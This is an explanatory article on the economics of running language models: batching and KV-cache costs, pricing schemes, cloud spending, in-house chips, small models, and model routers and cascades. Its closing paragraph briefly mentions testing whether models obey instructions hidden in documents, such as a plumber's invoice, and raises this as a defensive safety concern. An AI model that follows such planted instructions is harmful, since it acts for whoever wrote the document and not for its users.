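A platform that hosts a model runs it on chips that cost about the same per hour whether busy or idle. The cost per token therefore depends heavily on how many customers share each chip. Much of the pricing on these platforms determines who pays for idle time.

### From prompt to answer

When a request arrives, the server splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through the model's layers, usually several dozen. In each layer, the model combines a token's numbers with information from the tokens before it. This lets the model link "it" at the end of an insurance claim to a pipe mentioned in the first line. The server has the whole prompt from the start, so it can process thousands of tokens in parallel. Engineers call this stage prefill.

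The answer comes more slowly, because the model produces it one token at a time, in a stage called decoding. The last layer gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The server picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next, so an 800-token answer takes about 800 passes.

The server stores the intermediate results for each token in each layer so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again on every pass. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds. With the cache, only the newest token has to go through the layers. But the cache grows with every token, and for a long conversation it can take up gigabytes of memory.

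In prefill, the chip fetches each parameter from memory and uses it on many tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decoding, it fetches the parameters again for every new token, does comparatively little arithmetic with them, and spends much of its time waiting for memory. This is the main technical reason suppliers charge more for output tokens than for input tokens, often five or six times as much.

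### Sharing a chip

Batching makes decoding cheaper. The server fetches the parameters once and uses them to produce the next token of many customers' answers. Suppose the parameters take up W gigabytes, each customer's cache takes up S gigabytes, the chip reads R gigabytes a second, and B customers share it. If reading memory is the bottleneck, then producing one token for everybody takes

t = (W + B × S) / R

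seconds. If the chip costs C dollars a second, each token costs

C × t / B = (C / R) × (W / B + S)

The customers split the cost of reading the parameters, W, but the chip has to read each customer's cache separately. As B grows, the cost per token falls quickly and then levels off, while the wait for each token keeps growing. The table uses invented figures: 35 gigabytes of parameters, 1 gigabyte of cache per customer, and a chip that reads 7,000 gigabytes a second and costs $7 an hour.

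| Customers sharing the chip | Wait per token | Tokens per second for each customer | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 ms | 194 | $10.00 |
| 10 | 6.4 ms | 156 | $1.25 |
| 100 | 19.3 ms | 52 | $0.38 |
| 200 | 33.6 ms | 30 | $0.33 |

Going from one customer to ten cuts the cost by almost 90% and makes each token only 25% slower, while going from 100 to 200 saves another five cents but makes each token 74% slower. Memory also limits the number of customers, and a chip with 288 gigabytes would be full at 253.

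The formula leaves out the delay that prefill can cause other customers. If somebody submits a 200-page contract, everyone else's answers may stall while the chip reads it. Servers can reduce the delay by reading long prompts in pieces. They also let requests join or leave the batch after any token, so a short answer doesn't have to wait for a long one. A large platform can use one set of machines to read prompts and another to produce tokens. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Maia 300, Microsoft's next AI chip, is designed to pass the KV cache from the first set to the second.

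### What an agent's task costs

The server can also reuse a cache for later requests. An agent usually sends the same instructions and history at every step, with something new at the end. If the server still has the results for the repeated text, it can skip that part of prefill, and platforms pass on some of the savings as a discount. The repeated text has to be identical from the first token, because each token's results depend on everything before it. For example, a developer who puts the current time at the top of the prompt can lose the whole discount.

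An agent that needs 30 steps to finish a task might use 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens at each step. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, each step costs 4 cents for input and 2 cents for output, so the whole task costs $1.80.

If 18,000 of the input tokens are cached at a 90% discount, they cost 0.36 cents per step. The 2,000 new ones cost 0.4 cents, and the output still costs 2 cents. The task then costs about $0.83, or $0.86 if the first step is charged at full price because nothing is cached yet. Output rises from a third of the bill to almost three quarters, so shortening the agent's answers saves more than shortening its instructions.

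Real prices vary widely between models. At GPT-5.6 Sol's summer 2026 prices of $5 and $30 per million input and output tokens, the 30-step task would cost $4.80, or $2.37 with the same caching. The small model Luna cost one twenty-fifth as much as Sol on the insurance claim in the first section. If Luna's input and output prices are in the same proportion as Sol's, they are about $0.20 and $1.20, and the task would cost 19 cents without caching. Choosing a smaller model, or letting a router choose one, can therefore save more than caching when the smaller model does the job. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so these prices no longer apply to its newest products.

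Large customers may be paying less per token on average than a year earlier. Amazon (2026) reports that token volume on Bedrock grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending there by Fortune 500 companies grew nearly sevenfold. If those companies' token use grew as fast as total volume, they paid roughly 60% less per token. Their use may have grown at a different rate, though, and caching or a shift to cheaper models could lower the average without any cut in list prices.

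### Five ways to buy

| Way to buy | What the customer pays for | Who pays for idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | Tokens used | The platform |
| Reserved capacity | A fixed amount of capacity, used or not | The customer |
| Delayed batch processing | Tokens at a discount, with results hours later | The platform, though the work fills quiet hours |
| The customer's own hardware | Chips, electricity and staff | The customer |
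| Regional data zone | Tokens or reserved capacity within one region, often at a higher price | The platform for tokens, the customer for a reservation |

Reserved capacity gives steadier speed, and a lower price per token if the customer keeps it busy. Suppose a reservation costs $1 per million tokens when fully used, and the pay-per-token price is $2. The customer has to use more than half of the capacity to save money. An insurer whose staff work 40 hours a week would use it at most 24% of the time, at an effective price of at least $4.20 per million tokens. It would do better to pay per token, or to find work for the reserved capacity at night.

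Delayed batch processing suits work that can wait, such as sorting a backlog of old claims. (The name is confusing because the platform also batches customers' requests on a chip in ordinary use.) When Microsoft introduced the service for OpenAI's models in 2024, it charged half the normal price and aimed to return results within 24 hours. The platform can offer the discount because it chooses when to run the work, and using an otherwise idle chip adds little to its costs.

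A customer that runs models on its own hardware avoids paying the platform's profit margin but may not have enough work to use the chips fully. In the batching table, a firm with ten simultaneous users pays $1.25 per million tokens, while a platform with 100 pays $0.38 on the same chip. The firm also needs a model it is allowed to run, which usually means an open-weight one. Owning hardware can still make sense if the firm has steady, heavy use or data that must stay on its premises.

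A data zone keeps processing within a region such as the European Union. This makes it harder for the platform to even out demand, because it can't send European morning requests to American machines while most Americans are asleep. The platform therefore needs more spare chips in each zone to provide the same speed.

Model makers face the same choice on a much larger scale. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. That averages about $570 million a month. Developers who pay Anthropic by the token can stop at any time, so Anthropic bears the risk that they leave before its contract with Microsoft ends, while Microsoft bears the risk that Anthropic can't pay.

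### Spending and shortage

凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital equipment in July to September 2026, about three quarters of it on short-lived assets. That is about $34 billion. If those assets last five years, they will add about $1.7 billion to Microsoft's costs each quarter over that time, however much customers use them.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply," Herrera reports, so idle chips aren't the problem for now. Microsoft spent less than planned because other firms were late in delivering capacity it had ordered. Hood expected the company to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter and about $170 billion in the calendar year, down from the more than $175 billion it had expected in July.

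Other evidence supports Hood's claim that customers are queuing, though a company spending this much has an obvious reason to tell investors so. 凤凰网 reports her saying that engineers had freed up capacity by running processors and storage more efficiently, that Microsoft had put this capacity into its Foundry platform, and that token prices for high-quality models had been higher than expected. If demand had been weak, the freed capacity would more likely have stayed idle or pushed prices down. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* puts the value of its unfulfilled contracts at $677 billion, up 73% in a year. That is weaker evidence, because a few AI laboratories account for a large part of the total, and new commercial orders fell by 12% in the quarter, according to 凤凰网, which attributes the fall to an unusually large Azure order a year earlier.

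Amazon and Google are also spending heavily.

| Firm, July–September 2026 | Cloud revenue | Growth in a year | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $33.2 billion (Azure) | 48% | $45.2 billion | Expected to stay positive in the year to June 2027 |
| Amazon | $46.0 billion | 39% | $75.9 billion | −$42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Google | $30.7 billion | 103% | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion in the quarter |

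Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and capital spending. The figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The growth rates aren't directly comparable, because the companies count different things as cloud revenue. Google includes sales of whole computing systems built around its own chips. These sales were "a meaningful contributor" to growth, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Unlike monthly rental fees, revenue from selling a system comes in only once.

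### Who gets the chips

When capacity is short, a cloud company has to choose between its own products, large AI laboratories and ordinary developers. None of the three cloud companies publishes how it divides capacity among these groups, but the contracts give some idea of who has the strongest claim.

AI laboratories secure capacity years ahead, often before anyone has built the data centre. Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company could already see its largest deals into 2029. These deals cover hundreds of megawatts or even gigawatts of computing. Jassy said Amazon was also saving "a fair bit of capacity", and that as fast as it installs chips, "customers are gobbling it up".

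A firm allocates computing capacity to its own products through internal planning. Microsoft's Copilot customers have already paid for their seats and will complain or cancel if the assistant is slow. Herrera describes Microsoft as straining to balance its partners' needs against those of its own models.

Developers who pay by the token have the weakest claim to computing capacity. They get a quota, usually a limit on tokens per minute, and when the shared machines are full, their requests slow down or fail. They can pay for priority or reserve capacity, which favours firms that can predict their use and afford to commit. A shortage also makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a rival of the platform is getting poor service because the data centre is overloaded or because the platform is deliberately treating it worse.

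Microsoft seems to want more of this small-customer business. Millward reports that on the October call, Nadella said relying on "like four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" was "not a business", though he would still take very large orders "as long as the pricing is right". The preference makes commercial sense because large buyers can bargain hard, and thousands of smaller ones are unlikely to all leave at once. But large customers still make up much of Microsoft's order book. OpenAI alone accounted for 45% of it at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has now added its $44.9 billion. The decision to give the freed capacity to Foundry is better evidence of a change than Nadella's remark.

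### Why cloud companies design chips

Microsoft's Maia, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are alternatives to the graphics processors, or GPUs, that Nvidia sells for AI. A cloud company that designs its own chips still pays a manufacturer to make them, but it keeps the profit that Nvidia would have earned on the design. It also gains a second source of supply and more bargaining power with Nvidia. Designing a chip costs a great deal before the first one works, so it makes financial sense only for firms with enough work to use very large numbers of chips.

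Selling tokens makes it easier for a platform to switch chips. A customer who rents a machine may have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, but one who calls a model through an API doesn't see the chip, so the platform can change it without asking. Microsoft has started with services of this kind. Its current chip, Maia 200, already runs OpenAI's models, Microsoft's MAI models and Copilot, and Microsoft planned to extend it to GitHub Copilot and Foundry by the end of 2026, according to McCallion (2026), in *Microsoft weans itself off Nvidia chips with home-grown alternative*.

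Its successor, Maia 300, is due in 2027. Microsoft may install more than a million of these chips that year for its internal AI services, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. A rack of 96 chips uses about 167 kilowatts, so a million chips would need roughly 1.7 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Moving Copilot onto Maia could free Nvidia chips for customers who need them.

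Maia 300, described in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026), has 288 gigabytes of memory, as much as Nvidia's Rubin, but moves data to and from it about 20% more slowly. In the batching formula, cutting R by 20% raises the cost of a token by 25% if the chips cost the same. Microsoft's designers try to make up for this by fetching less data. The chip keeps what data it can in small, fast memory beside the processors and stores numbers in shorter formats. Halving the length of every stored number would halve both W and S, and therefore the cost per token, though shorter numbers can make a model less accurate.

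Microsoft says Maia 300 will process 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", which it doesn't name. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned the claim. Tokens per megawatt is hard to interpret because it depends on the model, the length of the prompts and how long customers are willing to wait. In the batching table, going from 10 to 100 customers more than triples the chip's output, but the chip would need far less than three times the power.

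Microsoft's efficiency figures for its two chips also seem inconsistent. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) reports the company's claim that Maia 200 produces up to 1.7 times as much output per watt as leading GPU systems. It also reports that Maia 300 does more than twice as much work per unit of electricity as Maia 200. If both chips were compared with the same GPUs on the same work, Maia 300 should be more than three times as efficient as those GPUs, but Microsoft claims only 1.4 times. The comparisons probably differ, since the Maia 200 figure covers AI features in Teams and Copilot, and the Maia 300 figure may involve newer GPUs.

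Even if the 40% is right, the saving on electricity is small. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws two kilowatts uses 16 cents of electricity an hour, compared with the $7 an hour assumed for the chip in the batching table. Efficiency is worth much more when a data centre can't get a larger power supply, because Microsoft can then sell 40% more tokens from the same site.

Nobody has published a figure for how much a cloud company saves by designing its own chips. The closest is from Amazon, whose customers saved more than $2 billion in the quarter by using Trainium and Graviton, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！* (2026). But Graviton is a general-purpose processor that also does a lot of work unrelated to AI, and the saving depends on what those customers would otherwise have bought. The figure is also little evidence of Amazon's own costs, because it measures what customers saved.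 Jassy says that owning the chip gives Amazon "structural cost advantages", and Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027. Google's sales of TPU systems also suggest a cost advantage, since outsiders wouldn't buy them if they were a poor deal. There is no comparable evidence from customers yet for Maia.

### From seats to usage

Copilot began with a flat monthly fee per user, or seat. Agents make that fee riskier for Microsoft because they widen the gap between light and heavy users. Suppose a seat costs $30 a month. At the illustrative prices above, 36 of the 30-step tasks would use up the fee, even with caching. A programmer who starts ten such tasks every working day would cost about $166 a month, while a colleague who asks for a few summaries might cost less than a dollar.

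GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and writing code, faced this problem early because programmers were among the first to use agents heavily. In 2025 it began charging 4 cents for each request beyond a monthly allowance, with higher rates for expensive models. The number of requests is a rough measure of usage, since a quick question and an hour of work by an agent can both start with one prompt. GitHub now meters its agent features in credits. According to Millward, Nadella said in October 2026 that customers' use of those credits had more than doubled.

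Microsoft 365 Copilot now combines a per-user licence with usage-based charges. The licence covers ordinary use, and some agent work costs credits on top. This moves the financial risk of heavy use from Microsoft to the employer, who can limit it with a spending cap. Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based charges by default from 1 December for small firms on the Copilot Business licence.

Nadella said the number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the July–September quarter. Without a starting number, we can't tell whether this business is still small. The default setting will also make later figures harder to interpret, because some customers will start using credits without choosing to.

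Metering also changes Microsoft's incentives, since it can gain when an agent uses more tokens, while under a flat fee it gains when the agent uses fewer. Nadella said he didn't want customers "token-maxxing", or using as many tokens as possible for little benefit. While chips are scarce, Microsoft has a reason to discourage this, because it can sell the saved capacity to someone else. Competition also gives it a reason to keep customers' costs down. Amazon says its Strands software for building agents cuts the cost of a task by 32% compared with similar tools using the same model. If chips become plentiful, Microsoft will have less reason to save capacity, and customers will have more reason to check what their agents use tokens for.

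Hood expects office customers to adopt usage-based pricing more slowly than programmers have. A software team can compare its bill with the code it received, but a manager has a harder time judging what a better-prepared meeting was worth.

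## When is a small model enough, and how does software choose?

For the insurance claim in the first section, the strongest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models cost 25 times as much as the cheapest. Using the cheapest model saves money only if it gets the claim right. Small models now handle many such jobs well, and platforms sell software designed to identify those jobs automatically.

### How makers get more out of fewer parameters

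A model's parameters hold both facts and general skills, such as following an argument or writing valid code, so a smaller model has less room for both. Microsoft's Phi series started from the idea that better training text could make up for some of this. Gunasekar and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, tested this idea with phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 grade a sample of code files by how much a student could learn from them. They then trained a simple classifier to predict those grades and used it to select about 6 billion tokens of code. GPT-3.5 generated roughly another billion tokens of textbook passages and Python exercises.

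Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, while StarCoder, with 12 times as many parameters, solved about 34%. Phi-1's training exercises might have resembled the test problems, so the researchers removed more than 40% of the exercises, targeting the most similar, and the retrained model still beat StarCoder.

The approach works better for skills than for facts. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, beat the much larger GPT-4o on graduate-level science and competition mathematics in Microsoft's own tests. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Phi-4 got 3% right and GPT-4o got 39%. Microsoft had trained Phi-4 to decline questions it was likely to get wrong, which explains a little of the gap. This weakness matters less for an agent that looks up all its facts with a search tool.

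Training Phi on synthetic textbooks is a simple form of distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. A firm that can run the large model itself can use the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, as well as the text it writes. After "the pipe burst because of the", a large model might give "frost" 60%, "cold" 25% and "corrosion" 10%. Training the small model to match all three numbers teaches it more than training it only on the word that came next in a document. Google has trained its Gemma models this way. The small model can also pick up the large one's mistakes.

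Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one job. LoRA, a cheap and common method, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, the add-on might be two thin grids, each with 4,096 × 16 numbers, whose product has the original shape. The developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An insurer could train one add-on for reading plumbers' invoices and another for sorting emails, and use both with the same base model.

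Makers can also store each parameter less precisely, which engineers call quantisation. Four bits can represent 16 different values. If a group of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7, those values can be 0.1 apart, and 0.43 becomes 0.4. A model with 4 billion parameters then takes up

4 billion × 4 bits = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

compared with 8 gigabytes at 16 bits. In practice it needs slightly more, because each group has its own scale, and the KV cache comes on top. The rounding usually costs little accuracy at 4 bits and more below that.

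Quantisation also speeds up decoding, because reading memory is usually the bottleneck. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second could produce at most 50 tokens a second with the 2-gigabyte version and about 12 with the 8-gigabyte one.

### Models on laptops and phones

A 2-gigabyte model fits on an ordinary laptop or a good phone. Microsoft, Google and Apple all let developers run models on such devices, but they differ in who chooses the model.

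| Product | Model | Who chooses it | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows' built-in AI functions | Phi Silica, a small Phi model | Microsoft | PCs with a fast enough AI chip |
| Foundry Local | One from Microsoft's list, or the developer's own | The developer | Windows and Mac computers |
| Gemini Nano | The smallest Gemini | Google | Recent Android phones, mostly expensive ones |
| Gemma | Downloadable models in several sizes | The developer | Any device with enough memory |
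| Foundation Models framework | Apple's on-device model | Apple | Devices that support Apple Intelligence |

When the device maker chooses the model, all apps share one copy, so an app doesn't have to include its own 2-gigabyte model. Apple's model had about 3 billion parameters when the framework launched in 2025. Apple compressed it to 2 bits per parameter, simulating the rounding during training so that the model could adapt to it. Apple recommended the model for tasks such as summarising and extracting information, and advised against relying on it for general knowledge. However, a system update can change the shared model, and developers then have to test their apps again.

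With Foundry Local or Gemma, developers can keep the same version for as long as they like. The September 2026 update that Brady describes lets developers register their own compatible models in Foundry Local without copying the files. Microsoft is also bringing its MAI models to Windows machines with a new Arm chip from Nvidia and MediaTek, according to The Stack.

Suppose an insurer's assessor is in a flooded cellar with no phone signal. A model on her phone can still fill in a claim form from her dictated notes. The notes can stay on the phone, which simplifies data protection, though the app's developer could still choose to upload them. The insurer pays no charge per token, but the work uses her battery and the insurer may have to buy better phones.

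Running the model on the device also avoids the trip to a data centre and back, so short answers can start sooner. Long answers may take longer overall because a phone has far less computing power than a server. The extra time a phone needs to process a 100-page policy could easily cancel out the time saved by avoiding the trip.

### The case for small models in agents

An agent built for one job needs only a narrow range of a large model's abilities. In many of its model calls, the claims agent just picks a tool or copies a policy number into the right field. Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, argue that small models should do most of this work, with large models used for the rest. They count a model as small if it runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models under 10 billion parameters.

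"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" relies mainly on benchmarks to show that small models are capable enough. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on common-sense reasoning and coding while running about 15 times as fast. The paper's claim that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o is too broad. In DeepSeek's own results, the small model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on competition mathematics, 55.5% to 16.0%, but lost on graduate-level science, 49.1% to 65.0%.

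They also think small models suit agents better. The software around an agent usually needs replies in one exact format, and a small model fine-tuned on that format alone is less likely to use another. The agent also produces training data as it works. A developer can log its calls, remove personal data, group similar calls, and fine-tune a small model for each group on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The developer repeats the process as the work changes.

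The third part of the argument is cost. Belcak and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to serve as a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters.

One objection to small models is that a large model of the same generation will always understand language better. Belcak and colleagues reply that fine-tuning and extra reasoning time can close the gap on a narrow task, and that agents already break hard problems into simple steps. This is persuasive for copying a policy number, but less so for deciding how to split up an unusual claim, because that decision has to be made before there are any simple steps to give a small model.

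They concede more to a second objection, that a specialist model may not have enough users to keep its chip busy. A model one tenth the size of the one in the last section's batching table, with a quarter of the cache per user, costs $1.04 per million output tokens on the same chip when it serves one user at a time. The large model costs $0.38 with 100 users, but the small model's cost falls to $0.31 with only four. The objection therefore applies mainly to specialist models that are nearly idle, and a platform can reduce that problem by running many customers' add-ons on one shared base model.

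Belcak and colleagues estimated what share of calls small models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. They based these estimates on what each agent does and did not replace the models and rerun the agents. The remaining calls are also likely to be longer and more expensive, so replacing 60% of calls could cut the bill by much less than 60%.

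Errors also add up across a task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the result, an agent completes a 30-step task 74% of the time. At 98% per step, that falls to 55%. A small model can therefore look almost as good as a large one on single calls and still fail many more tasks. Agents can notice and repair some mistakes, which narrows this gap, but testing calls separately won't show by how much.

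### Where small models match large ones

The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models as the default, except for reasoning that combines several pieces of information, safety-critical judgement, and synthesis of long documents. The 2026 results mostly fit this division, but nearly all of them come from companies that sell models.

One example is the smaller MAI model that Microsoft tuned for Excel. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* reports that user feedback puts the model on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks. The model can also run on Nvidia's A100 chips, which date from 2020, so Microsoft can save its newest chips for other work. User feedback is useful evidence because it reflects the jobs people actually do, but a user may rate a spreadsheet highly without noticing a wrong formula. The claim also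 leaves out uncommon tasks, where a small model is most likely to struggle.

AT&T divides its workload between two models. It says its tuned version of MAI Code 2 Flash beats GPT-6.1 Sol on standard analysis of its 5G network at one fiftieth of the cost, and it uses the larger MAI Code 2 for more complex work. On the same page, Microsoft AI reports that Alaska Airlines' model classifies aircraft reports with 91% accuracy, also ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. An error rate of nine in every hundred may be acceptable for sorting a queue, but not for deciding whether a plane can fly.

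These comparisons seem to be between a tuned model and a general one, so they are mostly evidence that tuning helps. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for the consultancy McKinsey, where a tuned MAI model beat GPT-5.5 at a tenth of the cost. A tuned GPT-5.5 might have done even better, but a cheap model that can do the task is enough for a buyer.

Usage figures can also mislead when models are given different tasks. CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* reports that programmers accept more of MAI-Code-1-Flash's suggestions in GitHub Copilot, and that its median token use is 10% lower. If programmers give the cheap model their easier tasks, both figures would look good even if it were no better than its rivals.

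Large models keep their advantage on hard problems. MAI Code 2 is cheap, but it trailed Claude Opus 5.5 by 14 points on work across whole code repositories. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models of about 7 billion parameters and left out the most difficult datasets because all 20 did badly on them. Among 13 larger models in the same study, GPT-5 had the best average and led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but much cheaper models equalled the best on some mathematics and factual questions.

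OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, so Luna and Haiku count as small only by price. A low price can also reflect a discount or a more efficient design.

### Routers and cascades

A model router predicts which model a request needs before any model has answered it. A cascade sends every request to the small model first, checks the answer, and sends the request to a larger model if the answer fails the check.

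Suppose a call costs s with the small model and f with the frontier model, and the small model solves a share h of requests. Ignoring the cost of checking, a cascade costs on average

s + (1 − h) × f

per request. This is less than f when h > s/f. With s = $0.002, f = $0.02 and h = 0.7, the average is $0.008, a saving of 60% compared with always using the frontier model. The small model would only have to solve more than 10% of requests for the cascade to save money.

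A perfect router would cost slightly less, at $0.0074, because it would avoid failed first attempts. But a real router has to estimate a request's difficulty without seeing an answer. Sending an easy request to the frontier model wastes money, and sending a hard one to the small model may produce a wrong answer that nobody catches.

How well the cascade works depends on how accurately it checks the small model's answers. If the check misses one in five of the small model's failures and wrongly rejects one in ten of its good answers, then out of 100 requests, 24 bad answers and 7 good ones go to the frontier model, and 6 bad answers reach the user. The average cost is $0.0082, almost the same as with a perfect check, so a developer couldn't detect the errors from the bill. If checking an answer also costs $0.004, the average rises to $0.0122.

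Cascades work best when the small model's answer is easy to check reliably, as with code that has tests or a form with fixed fields. A summary of a legal dispute is much harder to check. Cascades also add delay, because a request that fails the first time has to wait for both models. Agents need extra care because switching to a better model can't undo an action the small one has already taken, such as sending an email.

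### How Foundry and Copilot choose

Foundry's router is a small trained model, but not a language model. Microsoft trained it on hundreds of thousands of examples, from simple questions to agents' tool calls. According to Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, published in November 2026, the router can choose among more than 40 models. It first rules out any that can't serve the request, such as those that can't use the request's tools. It then uses the instructions, tool descriptions and conversation so far to estimate how well each remaining model would answer.

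The developer's setting determines which model the software picks. "Quality" selects the model with the best expected answer whatever the price, and "cost" strongly favours cheap models. "Balanced", the default, weighs answer quality against price. In the new automatic mode, a developer only has to write "auto" in place of the model's name.

Switching to a cheaper model in the middle of an agent's task can cost more, because one model can't use another's KV cache. The agent from the last section has 18,000 cached input tokens and 2,000 new ones. If it writes only 200 tokens to call a tool, staying with the same model costs 0.96 cents for that step, at the illustrative prices of $2 and $10 per million input and output tokens. A model at a quarter of the price would have to process all 20,000 input tokens afresh, and the step would cost 1.05 cents. Foundry's router can now keep a conversation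 on one model while the cache is likely to be available, though this feature is still in preview.

InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes other costs and limits of routing. Microsoft charges for the router's input on top of the chosen model's price. If an agent resends 20,000 tokens at each of 30 steps, that charge would apply to 600,000 tokens. The router can guarantee room only for prompts that fit the smallest model in its pool. Longer prompts succeed only if the router happens to pick a model that can take them. Adding one small model to the pool can therefore make an insurer's longest policy documents fail intermittently.

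In Microsoft 365 Copilot, people can pick a model from a menu or let Auto mode choose. *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) describes the September update that added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol to Word, Excel and other programs. Auto mode sends each task to the model predicted to give the best mix of quality, speed and cost. Millward reports that, according to Microsoft, 90% of Copilot queries used Auto mode.

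That figure shows how much influence the software has over which models people use. It is much weaker evidence of whether they like its choices, because most people leave settings as they find them. Microsoft also reported that user satisfaction rose by nearly 20% in the quarter, but new models that arrived in the same period could explain the rise. Microsoft could provide better evidence by publishing the share of auto-mode answers that users reject or request again from a different model. It could also publish how often auto mode picks Microsoft's own models, which matters for competition.

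### Do routers work?

Researchers have tested many routers, but the main comparisons don't include Foundry's. Li and colleagues ran ten routing methods, including one commercial router, on 21 datasets and 33 models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the methods' average scores for choosing among the 20 small models.

| How the model is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
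| RouterDC | 61.3% |
| The best single model, every time | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.9% |
| Avengers | 71.9% |
| The best model for each dataset, with hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each question if there is one, with hindsight | 91.6% |

The best routers beat the best single model by about four points and come close to what someone could achieve by knowing only which dataset a question came from. Li and colleagues infer that routers mostly learn broad subjects, such as sending mathematics to a model that is good at it. Avengers does this without training a neural network, by grouping similar questions and recording which models did well on each group.

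Some of the gap between 72% and 92% is luck. If 20 models guessed independently at a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, and no router could predict which. But routers also miss real differences between models. On questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, Avengers picked a correct one only about a quarter of the time. A separate study of 21 routers, which *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* cites, also attributes much of the gap to routers' failure to learn which model will get a particular question right.

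Li and colleagues tested cost savings on the 13 larger models. The best method cut costs by up to 31.7% while matching GPT-5's accuracy, or raised accuracy by up to 4% when cost was ignored. Several other methods couldn't match GPT-5's accuracy, including FrugalGPT, a cascade whose inventors had reported savings of up to 98% in their own tests. The commercial router, from OpenRouter, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chose from its own pool of models, which may explain part of the gap.

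The 31.7% is well below the 60% in the cascade example, partly because the researchers left out datasets that had become too easy. A router could save more in an office assistant, which gets many simple requests. But the result may not carry over to another customer or budget. *LLMRouter* (2026), which compares routers on a wider set of tasks, finds that the best router depends on both.

Microsoft says it has validated its router's savings on benchmarks, but InfoQ found no accuracy, cost or delay figures in the August announcement. Microsoft has published software that lets customers measure all three on their own requests. A customer should include the best single model in that test, since several of Li and colleagues' routers failed to beat it.

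### When users can't see which model answered

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the router that switched between a fast model and a slower reasoning model broke down for part of the first day. The choice of model was hidden, so users could not tell whether the router had failed or the model was disappointing until Sam Altman said the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

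Foundry includes the chosen model's name in every response it sends to the developer's software. The insurer's developers can log the name, but the claims handler in Teams sees it only if they choose to display it. If two handlers ask the same question and get different advice, they may not realise that the answers came from different models.

A single model can word its answer differently each time, and a router adds larger changes. In the August update that InfoQ describes, the default pool gained Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 models and lost four older models. Customers on the default setting got the new pool automatically, but the router could use Claude only if they had deployed it themselves. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer, warned that a new model can change how an application picks tools or refuses requests even when the application's code still works. He advises developers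 to test each new pool as they would any other software update.

An outage can also change which model answers. If the chosen model is unavailable, the router sends the request to the next most suitable one, and Microsoft turns this on by default. This keeps the service running, which is useful for a chatbot. But an insurer that has to explain a refused claim may have relied on an answer from a model the developers never tested for that job.

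Safety testing has the same problem, because the results for one model don't apply to another. Model makers test each version for things like harmful advice and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. If the insurer checked that GPT-5.6 Sol ignores a hidden instruction in a plumber's invoice, it still doesn't know whether a cheaper model in the pool would. Microsoft says Foundry applies one content filter to everything that passes through the router, but the models behind it can still behave differently.

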